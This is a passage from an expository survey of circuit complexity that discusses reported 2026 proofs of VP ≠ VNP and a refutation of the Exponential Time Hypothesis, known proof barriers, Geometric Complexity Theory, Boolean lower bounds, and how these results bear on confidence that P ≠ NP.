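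OpenAI's paper has about 30 pages, less than half the length of Anthropic's, but its Lean code runs to about 440,000 lines, six times as many as Anthropic's. 新智元 reports that OpenAI's bound, like Anthropic's, covers border circuits, although the Lean code covers only exact ones. Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred works, including a 1918 article by Hardy and Ramanujan and a manuscript by OpenAI. OpenAI dates its result to 6 November, more than two weeks before either company published, and leaves the question of priority to mathematicians.

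### Algebraic tools and their Boolean substitutes

*The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* describes P versus NP as a question about the power of a large OR over all 0/1 strings, and VP versus VNP as the same question about a large sum. The algebraic question seems easier because it has more structure to work with, and Quanta Magazine gives the same reason why many researchers expected it to be solved first. The table lists the standard facts that arguments about general algebraic circuits rely on. The last two are the ones a diagonalization needs, and both also hold for Boolean circuits.

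| Fact about algebraic circuits | Boolean substitute |
|---|---|
| Limiting the degree limits which terms can appear | Approximation by low-degree polynomials, but only for constant-depth circuits |
| A circuit splits cheaply into parts of equal degree | Only a partial one, slice functions |
| A few values are enough to find a coefficient | None in general |
| Small circuits of moderate degree have shallow equivalents | Open |
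| The rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks | Useful for monotone formulas, very weak for general ones |
| The permanent can express every family in VNP | SAT can express every problem in NP |
| One universal circuit can imitate all circuits of a given size | The same is true |

A polynomial can be split by degree. For example, (1 + x)(1 + y) has the parts 1, x + y and xy, of degree 0, 1 and 2. To split a whole circuit, which is also the first step in making it shallow, one replaces each gate with a separate gate for each degree. At a gate that multiplies f by g, the part of degree 2 is f₀g₂ + f₁g₁ + f₂g₀, where fᵢ and gᵢ are the parts of f and g of degree i. If the circuit's polynomial has degree d, one can then discard all terms of degree higher than d at every gate, because they don't affect the result. A Boolean circuit has no comparable class of intermediate results that one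 can safely discard.

Slice functions are the nearest Boolean analogue. The kth slice of a function agrees with it on inputs with exactly k ones, and is 0 on inputs with fewer ones and 1 on inputs with more. Stuart Berkowitz showed in 1982 that NOT gates can reduce the circuit size of a slice function only by a polynomial amount. This simplifies the problem, but slicing sorts only the inputs to the whole circuit, whereas the algebraic method also sorts what each gate computes.

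Coefficients are another case where the two kinds of circuit differ. If f is a polynomial of degree 2 in one variable x, the coefficient of x is

(−3·f(0) + 4·f(1) − f(2))/2.

A polynomial of degree d is determined by d + 1 values, so a circuit for f gives a slightly larger circuit for each of its coefficients. A Boolean function also has coefficients if we write it as a multilinear polynomial (one with no variable raised to a power above 1) over the field with two elements. The coefficient of x₁·x₂·…·xₙ is the XOR of the function's values on all 2^n inputs, so it is 1 exactly when the number of satisfying inputs is odd. Finding this coefficient is therefore as hard as any problem in ⊕P.

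Rank is also much less useful in the Boolean setting. Alexander Razborov used it in 1990 to prove superpolynomial lower bounds for monotone Boolean formulas, which have no NOT gates. Two years later he proved that rank, along with a broad class of similar measures, cannot give more than a linear lower bound for formulas with NOT gates. If a Boolean version of Anthropic's proof had the same two cases, the rank case would need a different measure.

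Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog Computational Complexity, discusses a recent parallel from matrix multiplication in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). OpenAI proved that any algebraic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, over any field. No one has proved a corresponding bound for Boolean circuits. Gasarch thinks the smart bet is that the bound also holds for Boolean circuits but will go unproved for a long time, though he then advises readers to wait 35 days.

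Fortnow thinks VP ≠ VNP supplies no technique for handling the full power of computation. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among other things, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves the problem of finding large groups of mutual friends in a social network. 张 relays similar comments from two researchers quoted in New Scientist. Varun Kanade of Oxford says P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, and Tom Gur of Cambridge calls the new results a powerful tool whose range of application is still to be studied.

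### Relativization

Three theorems rule out whole families of methods for settling P versus NP. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay proved the first in 1975. They considered programs that can query an oracle to learn, in a single step, whether a string belongs to a fixed set. They found a set A for which P and NP are equal when all programs can query an oracle for A, and a set B for which P and NP differ when all programs can query an oracle for B.

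They chose as the oracle A a problem in PSPACE to which every other problem in PSPACE reduces. A polynomial-time program that can query A can therefore solve any problem in PSPACE. An NP program that can query A can't solve anything outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can try every proposed solution and compute A's answers itself.

They built B by diagonalization. The problem is to decide whether B contains any string of length n, which is in NP relative to B because one query is enough to check a proposed string. They took the first polynomial-time program and chose n so large that the program couldn't query all 2^n strings of that length in its running time. They ran it, answering "no" to every query about a string of length n. If the program's output was that B had no string of that length, they added one it hadn't queried. If the output was that B had one, they left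 them all out. The program was wrong in both cases. They then did the same to each later program, using a greater length each time.

A proof relativizes if it remains correct when all programs have access to the same oracle. The argument about the program D relativizes, because D can run another program without knowing how the oracle works. Since one oracle makes P and NP equal and another makes them different, no relativizing proof can settle whether P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) uses relativization as its example of a formal barrier, in contrast to the informal remark in many papers that their own methods go no further.

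Nobody has yet explained how the November proofs relate to this barrier. Aaronson thinks there is probably an explanation of how they avoid a version of it for algebraic circuits, but says he can't give it yet. The first commenter on his post asked whether such a version exists.

Suppose circuits could use an extra gate for a polynomial that already has sums over 0/1 assignments built into it, nested to any depth, with a limit on the degree. Summing over another set of assignments would then add no power, so VP and VNP with this gate should be equal. A correct proof of VP ≠ VNP must therefore fail for circuits with the extra gate, so it has to use some property of addition and multiplication that the extra gate lacks. If AND, OR and NOT gates shared that property, it would be encouraging for attempts to adapt the proofs to Boolean circuits.

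### Natural proofs

The second theorem concerns circuit lower bounds. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich noticed in 1994 that most of the known proofs show that some particular function has a property that no function with small circuits has. They call such a proof natural if the property meets two further conditions. A program must be able to test for it in time polynomial in the length of the function's truth table, which has 2^n entries for n input bits, and a random function must have it with at least a modest probability.

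A natural proof against P/poly would break pseudorandom functions that cryptographers believe are secure. A small circuit can compute a pseudorandom function using a secret key, but the function's values look like coin flips to anyone without the key. Cryptographers believe that for some of these functions, distinguishing the values from real coin flips takes time 2^(k^ε), where k is the key length and ε is a positive constant. If k is a large enough power of n, the number of input bits, this time exceeds any fixed power of 2^n. An attacker could then read the whole truth table and still be unable to tell the difference in time polynomial in the table's length.

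But an attacker could tell a pseudorandom function from a random one by testing for the property from a natural proof. A modest share of random truth tables have the property, but no pseudorandom ones do, because pseudorandom functions have small circuits. So if strong pseudorandom functions exist, there is no natural proof that any problem is outside P/poly.

Aaronson writes that diagonalization should let the November proofs avoid this barrier. A diagonal argument builds one special function, here a polynomial, by going through the circuits that must not compute it, so it does not need a property that random functions share. The function does have the property that no circuit of size s computes it, and random functions have that property too. But the obvious test for it goes through about 2^(s log s) circuits, which takes far too long if s is a large power of n.

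The rank case of Anthropic's proof looks more like a natural argument, because rank is easy to compute and a random matrix almost always has full rank. If rank alone had been enough for general algebraic circuits, the proof would have been natural in the algebraic sense. The proof presumably uses diagonalization where measures of this type fail.

### Algebrization

By the 1990s complexity theorists had proofs that do not relativize. The main new technique was arithmetization, which replaces a logical formula with a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. Combining arithmetization with diagonalization gives lower bounds that get past both earlier barriers. One example, from Aaronson's *Barriers to proving P!=NP and moving this blog*, is that PP, the decision version of #P, does not have linear-size circuits. This led him and Avi Wigderson to ask whether there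 was a third barrier, which they found in 2008.

Aaronson and Wigderson's algebraic relativization, or algebrization, changes the rules for oracles. Machines on one side of a comparison can still query whether a string is in a set A. Machines on the other side can query the values of an extension of A, a low-degree polynomial that equals 1 at strings in A and 0 at other strings, and is also defined at points whose coordinates are not bits. Arithmetization works under these rules, but Aaronson and Wigderson proved that no proof that works under them can settle whether P = NP.

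For one direction they again used an oracle that solves every problem in PSPACE. The oracle's extension is no harder to compute than the oracle itself, so NP with the extension is still no more powerful than P with the oracle.

The other direction required hiding an n-bit string from a program that can query values of the extension. Suppose the program queries q points, where q < 2^n.

1. A multilinear polynomial in n variables has 2^n coefficients. Requiring it to vanish at the q points gives q linear equations, so there is a nonzero solution m.
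2. Since m is not the zero polynomial, it is nonzero at some string w of n bits. Scale it so that m(w) = 1.
3. Multiply m by the polynomial that is 1 at w and 0 at every other string of bits. The product still vanishes at all q points, and its degree in each variable is at most 2.

The product is an extension of the set that contains only w. Every query the program made returned 0, as it would have if the set were empty, so the program cannot distinguish this set from the empty set. An NP program with access to A can confirm with one query that w is in the set.

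This barrier matters for any attempt to carry the November method over to Boolean circuits. The obvious plan would be to arithmetize a Boolean circuit, apply algebraic tools to the resulting polynomial, and then diagonalize. This plan could not prove P ≠ NP if every step also worked when programs had oracle access to a set and its extension. A successful proof would have to use some property of Boolean circuits that such oracles do not preserve.

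### Algebraic natural proofs

Algebraic complexity theory has its own version of the natural proofs barrier. It uses polynomials whose variables stand for the coefficients of other polynomials. For example, ax² + bx + c is a constant times the square of a polynomial of degree at most 1 exactly when b² − 4ac = 0. For x² + 1, b² − 4ac equals −4, so x² + 1 is not of this form, even over the complex numbers. We can call b² − 4ac an equation for the squares. Similarly, an equation for VP would be a nonzero polynomial that vanishes on the coefficients of every polynomial with small circuits. If such an equation did not vanish on the permanent's coefficients, the permanent would have no small circuits.

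Two groups proposed in 2017 and 2018 that such a proof should count as algebraically natural if the equation has a small circuit relative to its number of variables. Those variables are the coefficients of a polynomial, and a multilinear polynomial in n variables has N = 2^n of them, so a small circuit is one whose size is polynomial in 2^n. The definition needs no separate condition about random polynomials, because a nonzero equation is nonzero at almost all points. Rank arguments are algebraically natural, since a determinant can test whether a matrix has full rank and determinants have small circuits.

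It is unclear whether a barrier exists here. Efficient equations exist for the polynomials in VP with suitably bounded coefficients, and over a finite field they exist for all of VP and VNP. The main evidence for a barrier is conditional. *If VNP is hard, then so are equations for it* (Kumar, Ramya and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in characteristic 0, VNP has no efficient equations if the permanent needs circuits of exponential size.

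The method is that of Kabanets and Impagliazzo, with coefficients in place of the variables of a circuit under test. It replaces each of the N variables in any efficient equation with an M × M permanent, using overlapping sets of seeds as before. If the permanent is hard enough, the result is not zero, so some choice of constants for the seeds gives N coefficients on which the equation does not vanish. If M is polynomial in n, the polynomial with these coefficients is in VNP, because it is a sum of 2^n terms, each with an easily described permanent as its coefficient. So the equation does not vanish on all of VNP.

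The November bounds are too weak for this theorem, which requires that the M × M permanent need more than 2^(Cn) gates, a fixed power of N, for some constant C. An exponential bound of 2^(M^δ) would allow M to be polynomial in n, but with Anthropic's bound, M has to be about 2^O(n^(3/4)). If we set the constant in that exponent to 1, a polynomial in 10,000 variables would have coefficients that are permanents of matrices with 2^1000 rows. The argument then rules out efficient equations only for the class of polynomials that can be written as permanents of size 2^O(n^(3/4)), which is much larger than VNP.

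If the permanent needs exponential size, the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies that any efficient equation for VP must be nonzero somewhere on VNP, so finding one would give another proof of VP ≠ VNP. It is still open whether VP has efficient equations over the rational or complex numbers, and a proof that ends in a diagonalization does not have to produce one.

### Geometric Complexity Theory

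Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni started Geometric Complexity Theory (GCT) in 2001 as a long-term program for attacking P versus NP with algebraic geometry and representation theory, the study of symmetry through linear algebra. Its first goal was to show that the permanent of an n × n matrix cannot be written as the determinant of an m × m matrix with m polynomial in n. Progress was slow until *OpenAI Math Collection* listed a lower bound on m of order n³ in October 2026. The November theorems made the bound superpolynomial. Aaronson says the two papers do not use GCT and take a more direct route, and Fortnow finds essentially no algebraic geometry in Anthropic's paper.

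GCT uses the set of all polynomials that one can get from the m × m determinant by replacing its entries with linear combinations of variables, together with all limits of such polynomials. The permanent has degree n and the determinant has degree m, so one multiplies the permanent by the (m − n)th power of an extra variable to make the degrees match. Mulmuley and Sohoni conjectured that this product lies outside the set if m is polynomial in n.

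The border versions of the November bounds also prove this conjecture. If the multiplied permanent were in the set, setting the extra variable to 1 would give the permanent as a limit of determinants of size m. Determinants have small circuits, so the permanent would have small border circuits, which the bounds rule out.

The program's intended proof was quite different and used representation theory. Changes of variables act on the determinant's set of limits and on the permanent's, and representation theory breaks the polynomial functions on each set into basic pieces of various types. If the permanent were a limit of determinants, no type could occur more often for the permanent than for the determinant, so finding a type that does, called an obstruction, would prove a lower bound. The permanent and determinant suit this approach because the symmetries of each determine it up to a constant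 factor. For example, swapping two rows or two columns leaves the permanent unchanged. Random polynomials do not have these symmetries, so a proof that uses the symmetries need not be natural.

Researchers first hoped to find types that occur for the permanent and never for the determinant. In 2016 Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that no such types exist when m is at least n^25. 新智元 mentions this result as a dead end that later work could avoid. An obstruction could still be a type that occurs for both but more often for the permanent. The November theorems do not show that such a type exists, because the permanent's set of limits can lie outside the determinant's even if no type occurs more often for the permanent.

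Other methods have now reached GCT's first target, but no program has reached its later one, P versus NP. GCT's geometric questions also remain open, including whether obstructions exist for the separation now proved. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that he could not say what the result means for the program's future.

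## Boolean lower bounds that may now be within reach

Most open questions about Boolean circuits should be easier than P versus NP, either because the circuits are weaker than P/poly or because the computational problems are harder than SAT. Several of these questions concern the permanent.

The weaker circuits have polynomial size but limited depth. AC⁰ circuits have constant depth, and their AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs. ACC⁰ adds gates that count modulo a fixed number. TC⁰ circuits also have constant depth but use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. NC¹ circuits have two-input gates and depth at most a constant times log n. They solve the same problems as polynomial-size Boolean formulas.

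Each of these classes contains the ones before it, and all lie inside NC². So if Fortnow's Boolean counterpart of VP ≠ VNP is true, the permanent is outside all of them. The table lists the main targets, roughly in order of difficulty. Circuits are non-uniform unless otherwise noted. E^NP is the class of problems solvable in time 2^O(n) with an NP oracle.

| Target | Nearest results |
|---|---|
| The permanent has no ACC⁰ circuits | It has no uniform TC⁰ circuits, and NQP, a larger version of NP, is not contained in ACC⁰ |
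| The permanent has no TC⁰ circuits | A function in E^NP needs n^(2.5−ε) gates at depth 2 |
| The permanent has no NC¹ circuits | Håstad's 1998 bound of about n³ for formulas computing an explicit function |
| NEXP or E^NP has problems outside P/poly | A function in E^NP needs Ω(n√(log n)) gates |
| NP has problems outside P/poly | A function in P needs 4n − O(log n) gates |

### The permanent and shallow circuits

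Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent has no uniform TC⁰ circuits, meaning TC⁰ circuits that a very fast program can generate. The proof assumes that the permanent does have such circuits and derives a contradiction using the time hierarchy theorem, by which some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time program.

1. Every problem in PP then has them as well, because PP questions reduce to permanents. A program can generate and evaluate these circuits in polynomial time, so PP = P and the whole counting hierarchy collapses to P.
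2. Take a problem that needs exponential time, and add exponentially many zeros to the end of each input. The running time is now polynomial in the length of the input, so the padded problem is in P and has uniform TC⁰ circuits. Relative to the original length, these circuits have exponential size but still constant depth.
3. Each majority gate in them asks whether more than half of exponentially many bits are 1, which is a PP question. With a constant number of layers, the original problem is in the counting hierarchy, and therefore in P. This contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

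Step 3 needs uniform circuits, because a program has to work out which gates feed into which. Non-uniform circuits of exponential size can compute every function, so the same argument gives no lower bound for them.

In 2018, Cody Murray and Ryan Williams proved that NQP is not contained in non-uniform ACC⁰. NQP is NP with the time limit raised from polynomial to 2^((log n)^c) for any constant c. Their result doesn't establish the same bound for the permanent, because a certificate for an NQP problem can be longer than any polynomial, and nobody knows how to express such a problem as a permanent of polynomial size.

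Bounds for non-uniform TC⁰ are much weaker. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, 2026) gives a function in E^NP that needs n^(2.5−ε) weighted majority gates at depth 2, for any ε > 0. The best earlier bounds, about ten years old, were below n². *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) proves a bound of almost n³ on the number of wires rather than gates. A separation from TC⁰ would need a bound above every power of n, at every constant depth.

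The November theorems prove the algebraic version of all three targets for the permanent, since they rule out polynomial-size algebraic circuits of any depth. To apply to ACC⁰, TC⁰ or NC¹, they would have to be functional lower bounds, which depend only on the permanent's values on 0/1 inputs. The method of proof may be more useful here than the theorems. Allender's argument and the November proofs both use diagonalization to prove lower bounds for the permanent, but Allender's applies only to circuits that a program can generate. The November proofs also cover non-uniform algebraic circuits, apparently by compressing them first. No comparable way is known to compress Boolean circuits with majority gates, or even the weaker ACC⁰ circuits.

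### Williams's method

The theorem of Murray and Williams and the bound of Chen, Tal and Wang both come from a method that Williams introduced in 2010. The method uses a faster algorithm for analysing circuits to prove that the circuits are weak. Williams writes in a survey that students of the field learn early to think of these two tasks, designing algorithms and proving lower bounds, as opposed.

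The lecture slides *Algorithms as Lower Bounds* outline the argument for ACC⁰. A problem in NEXP amounts to asking whether an exponentially long 3-SAT formula, in which each clause has three literals, is satisfiable. The formula is too long to write down quickly, but a small circuit can describe it by computing any requested clause. If NEXP had ACC⁰ circuits, every satisfiable formula of this kind would have a satisfying assignment that a small ACC⁰ circuit could describe by computing any requested bit.

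A nondeterministic program could then guess the circuit for the assignment and combine three copies of it, one for each variable in a clause, with the circuit for the formula. The combined circuit D takes the number of a clause as input and outputs 1 if the assignment violates that clause. The assignment satisfies the formula exactly when D is unsatisfiable. Trying all the clauses takes about 2^n steps, but an algorithm that tests D slightly faster would let the program solve every problem in NEXP faster than the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem allows.

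Williams found such an algorithm for ACC⁰ circuits. It makes one copy of the circuit for each setting of the first n^δ inputs, where δ is a small constant, and joins the copies with an OR gate. The new circuit is much larger but has only n − n^δ inputs. The algorithm then rewrites this circuit in the two-layer form of Yao, Beigel and Tarui and evaluates it on all 2^(n − n^δ) inputs in little more time than it takes to write down the answers. Williams used this algorithm to prove NEXP ⊄ ACC⁰ in 2011, and Murray and Williams later strengthened the result to NQP ⊄ ACC⁰.

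For circuits of unlimited depth, even a tiny saving over exhaustive search would give a lower bound. By Williams's theorem, NEXP has problems outside P/poly if there is a fixed superpolynomial function s such that, for every k, some algorithm decides the satisfiability of circuits with n inputs and n^k gates in 2^n/s(n) steps. No such algorithms are known, but a different advance in satisfiability algorithms, made in October 2026, led to a new lower bound.

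### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some constant c > 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

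2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula. The same bound holds for clauses of any fixed length, so it also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the exponent approaches n as the clauses get longer. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm found by a Claude model. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments as well as detecting whether there are any, and both companies published Lean proofs.

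According to *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026), OpenAI's algorithm treats the formula as a tensor network. Each way of labelling the network's wires with bits gives a product of entries from small tables, and the number of solutions is the sum of these products. The algorithm computes this sum recursively modulo a power of 2 larger than the number of possible assignments, so the remainder is the exact count. It can skip many terms of the recursion because they are divisible by that power of 2.

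The algorithm is of no practical use, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using the original paper's parameters, that it is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

Its exponent is also only slightly below n, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with the conjecture that for some constant c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) likewise argues that Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, which is weaker than ETH, remains plausible.

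Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not help with NP problems such as Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) nevertheless shows, as a general consequence of the algorithm, that a deterministic program can simulate t steps of any nondeterministic multitape Turing machine in time 2^O(t · log log t / √(log t)). By comparison, exhaustive search over the machine's choices takes time 2^O(t).

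### A superlinear bound for E^NP

The new algorithms, combined with Williams's method, imply that E^NP contains problems that linear-size Boolean circuits cannot solve. The quantitative argument also needs a 2013 theorem of Hamid Jahanjou, Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, which gives very simple circuits for describing long formulas. Wu and Wang set out the steps.

1. By the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, there is a yes-or-no question about each number n that a nondeterministic program can answer in time 2^n, but that no nondeterministic program can answer in time 2^(n/2) for every n.
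2. Translate the question for n into a 3-SAT formula Φ with about 2^n clauses, up to a polynomial factor. By the theorem of Jahanjou, Miles and Viola, each bit in the description of a clause depends on only a constant number of bits of the clause's address. A circuit with O(n) gates can therefore compute any requested clause.
3. Let W be the problem of finding the ith bit of the alphabetically first assignment that satisfies Φ, where i has length proportional to n. W is in E^NP, because a program can find the assignment one bit at a time by asking the oracle whether what it has so far can be extended to a satisfying assignment.
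4. Suppose that W has circuits with s gates. A nondeterministic program can guess such a circuit and combine three copies of it with the circuit for Φ, as in the argument for ACC⁰. The combined circuit has 3s + O(n) gates and outputs 1 if the guessed assignment violates the clause at the given address.
5. Turn the combined circuit into a 3-SAT formula with one variable for each input and gate. This formula is satisfiable exactly when the guessed assignment violates some clause of Φ. It has O(s) variables and O(s) clauses, and for formulas with this few clauses the new algorithms take only 2^O(s/√(log s)) steps.

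If s = c·n·√(log n), then s/√(log s) is about c·n. For a small enough constant c, the whole procedure takes fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, which contradicts step 1. W therefore needs Ω(m√(log m)) gates at infinitely many input lengths m.

The refutation of ETH makes this bound superlinear. If the best algorithm for 3-SAT took 2^(δN) steps on N variables, the last step would take time about 2^(3δs). We would then get a contradiction only for s below about n/(6δ), so the lower bound would be linear.

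Wu and Wang credit this bound to OpenAI's paper. According to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, it is the first superlinear bound for E^NP. Researchers had already proved a much stronger bound for a somewhat larger class, symmetric exponential time, which needs circuits of nearly the maximum possible size. In that class, two provers each submit a string, one arguing for "yes" and the other for "no", and a program reads both strings and decides between them. The prover who is right must have a string that wins whatever the other submits.

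Wu and Wang extend the bound to circuits with two-input XOR gates and AND and OR gates of any size, where it becomes Ω(m√(log m)/log log m). An OR gate with 1,000 inputs, which would normally take 999 two-input gates, counts as one gate here. Step 5 is harder for these circuits because such a gate leads to a clause with 1,001 literals, and splitting that into short clauses would add about 1,000 variables. Wu and Wang instead add one bit for each long clause. The bit can be 1 only if every literal in the clause is false, and setting it to 1 flips the sign with which the assignment is counted. A true clause therefore contributes 1, and a false clause contributes 1 − 1 = 0. The signed total is the number of solutions in which an even number of these bits are 1, minus the number in which an odd number are. The October algorithms can compute both numbers because they count solutions.

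In another version, the Ω(m√(log m)) bound still holds if the circuit may also use εm/log m majority gates of any size, for some small constant ε. This is far from a bound for TC⁰, whose circuits can have any polynomial number of majority gates, but it holds for circuits of any depth.

The October and November results lead to very different kinds of lower bound.

| | From the refutation of ETH | From the proofs of VP ≠ VNP |
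|---|---|---|
| Hard function | A problem in E^NP | The permanent |
| Circuits | Boolean | Algebraic |
| Best bound | Ω(n√(log n)) | 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) |
| Input sizes | Infinitely many | All large n |

The algebraic bound is much larger and concerns a far more natural function, but only the bound from ETH applies to general Boolean circuits. The ETH bound is barely superlinear. If its constant were 1, a circuit for a problem with 2^64 input bits would need 8 gates per input bit.

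### From slightly superlinear to superpolynomial

In November 2026, *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* described two modest-looking open problems as beyond current techniques. One was to show that a problem in E^NP needs Ω(n log n) Boolean gates, and the other was to find, over a finite field, an explicit polynomial in t variables that needs algebraic circuits larger than order t log t. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP solved the algebraic problem the same month, so such judgements can go out of date quickly. The Boolean problem remains open.

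By the argument for E^NP, a 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^O(N/log N) steps on formulas with N variables and O(N) clauses would raise the bound to Ω(n log n). A bound of n^k by this route would need an algorithm that took about 2^O(N^(1/k)) steps, and a superpolynomial bound would need one that took 2^(N^o(1)). Fortnow notes that an algorithm this fast would also give subexponential algorithms for everything in NP, and that OpenAI's result does not come close to one.

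The October algorithms do not meet Williams's original condition for NEXP ⊄ P/poly, although that condition looks easier to meet because it compares the running time with the number of inputs rather than the number of gates. A circuit with 1,000 inputs and a million gates becomes a formula with about a million variables. If the constant in the exponent is 1, the new bound allows about 2^224,000 steps, while trying every input takes only 2^1,000 evaluations of the circuit. Meeting the condition would take an algorithm that saves time on circuits with many more gates than inputs.

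VP ≠ VNP does not give us a Boolean lower bound. The theorem of Kabanets and Impagliazzo does not help, because its conclusion is that either a Boolean or an algebraic lower bound holds, and the algebraic one is now known. The same is true of an older result, which says that either MA has, for every fixed k, problems that need Boolean circuits with more than n^k gates, or the permanent is hard for algebraic circuits. In 2009 Santhanam proved the MA bound without the algebraic alternative, but his theorem gives the MA programs one extra bit of information for each input length. Whether MA has such problems without that bit remains open.

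A strong enough lower bound for exponential time would also give lower bounds for NP. Suppose that some problem in NE, where checking a solution takes time 2^O(m), needs more than 2^m/(2m) gates on inputs of m bits. Padding each input to length N = 2^(m/(k+1)) puts the problem in NP. Since 2^m = N^(k+1), the padded problem needs more than N^k gates once N is large. So for every fixed k, NP would have a problem that needs more than n^k gates. Nobody has yet proved a bound even slightly above linear for a problem in NP.

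### Explicit functions and NP

The best lower bounds for NP problems on general Boolean circuits are still linear. These records usually allow any two-input gate, including XOR. In 2022 Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang proved a bound of 3.1n − o(n) for a function in P. Om Swostik Mishra and Rahul Santhanam raised this to 3.5n − o(n) in 2026, and *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) credits them with 4n − O(log n). The bounds can be higher if XOR must be built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and Kazuo Iwama and Hiroki Morizumi reached 5n − o(n) for such circuits in 2002.

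Almost all of these bounds come from gate elimination, which means fixing an input to 0 or 1 and counting the gates that are no longer needed. For example, setting one input of an AND gate to 0 makes its output 0, so that gate and every gate that uses its output can be removed. If some input can always be fixed to remove at least three gates, and this continues for almost all n inputs, the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates.

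Yianni and Allahyar apply the method to 3-SAT itself. For their encoding of formulas as n bits, the obvious bound was n − 1, because every bit can affect the answer. They fix a small share of the bits so that the formula is satisfiable exactly when many independent tests on the remaining bits succeed. They then give each XOR-type gate a weight of 7 and every other gate a weight of 4, with small deductions for certain inputs. Fixing an input lowers the total weight by at least 14, so the total is at least about 14n. At least about n of the gates must be AND-type, because the function has the highest possible degree as a polynomial over the field with two elements. Raising the weight of those gates from 4 to 7 adds another 3n. With every gate weighing 7, the total is at least about 17n, so the circuit has at least about (17/7)n, or 2.43n, gates.

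This is below the record for functions in P, even though 3-SAT is NP-complete. A reduction to 3-SAT can make the input longer, so a linear lower bound may not carry over. If the reduction turns t bits into a formula of n = t² bits, a lower bound of 4t gates becomes only 4√n.

Gate elimination is unlikely to prove much stronger lower bounds than it already has. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that no explicit function in NP is known to need even 10n gates, and that one formal version of the method cannot prove bounds above 5n. The November proofs do not supply a replacement. There is still no technique for proving that the number of Boolean gates needed to compute an explicit function in NP grows faster than the number of inputs.

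Restricting circuit depth makes much stronger bounds possible. The k-clique problem is to find k people in a network of n who all know one another. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) proves that circuits of any fixed depth h need n^Ω(k) gates to solve it for k up to about n^(1/(h−1)). The same bound for circuits of unrestricted depth would prove that NP is not contained in P/poly, even if it held only for some slowly growing k.

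The proof uses a random network with a hidden clique of k people. Each input bit of the circuit gives information about only two people, but the output depends on all k members of the clique, so some gate must combine information about small parts of the clique into information about a large part. Any particular gate is very unlikely to do this for a clique hidden at random, so the circuit needs a great many gates. Bounding that probability requires a theorem that constant-depth circuits behave like low-degree polynomials. This is not true of deep circuits, and Chukhin considers lower bounds for general models of computation "far beyond current techniques".

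A less ambitious goal is a superlinear lower bound for circuits of depth O(log n). Valiant showed that any such circuit of linear size can be converted to a depth-3 circuit with 2^O(n/log log n) gates, so a larger lower bound at depth 3 would be enough. For forty years the record at depth 3 was Johan Håstad's 2^Ω(√n). OpenAI exceeded it in September 2026, and Xin Li and Yan Zhong have since reached 2^Ω(√(n log n)) in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). For a million inputs, with all constants set to 1, Håstad's exponent is 1,000 and the new one is about 4,500, but a superlinear bound through Valiant's theorem would require more than 230,000.

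The day after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Fortnow wrote on the Computational Complexity blog that settling P versus NP remains "far out of reach for man or machine".

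## How far the proofs should raise confidence that P ≠ NP

VP ≠ VNP bears on two separate beliefs: that P ≠ NP, and that a proof of P ≠ NP is near. Aaronson's opinion on the first hardly changed in November, but he changed his mind about the second within two days of the proofs.

### Whether P ≠ NP is true

Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *AI's assault on the impossible* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. The reasons are mostly informal. On 1 November, Gasarch posted his own reasons, written two years earlier, on the blog Computational Complexity. One is that many people have looked for a fast program for SAT without finding one, but he is more impressed that such a program would also solve every other problem in NP. Fortnow's reason, given on the same blog in December, is that P = NP would mean some algorithm can always find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack, which seems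 impossible to him.

These reasons concern programs for SAT, so VP ≠ VNP adds little to them. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) somewhat weakens the first reason, since it shows that researchers can try for decades and still miss a faster algorithm.

Aaronson had been 97% confident that P ≠ NP. He lowered this to 95% when ETH fell and raised it to 96% after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. A rule of probability shows what the second change amounts to. If a statement A implies a statement B, and we learn that B is true, then

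new probability of A = (old probability of A) / (old probability of B).

Suppose for now that P ≠ NP implies VP ≠ VNP. Then the proofs should raise the probability of P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% only if the probability of VP ≠ VNP was already 0.95/0.96, or about 99%, before them.

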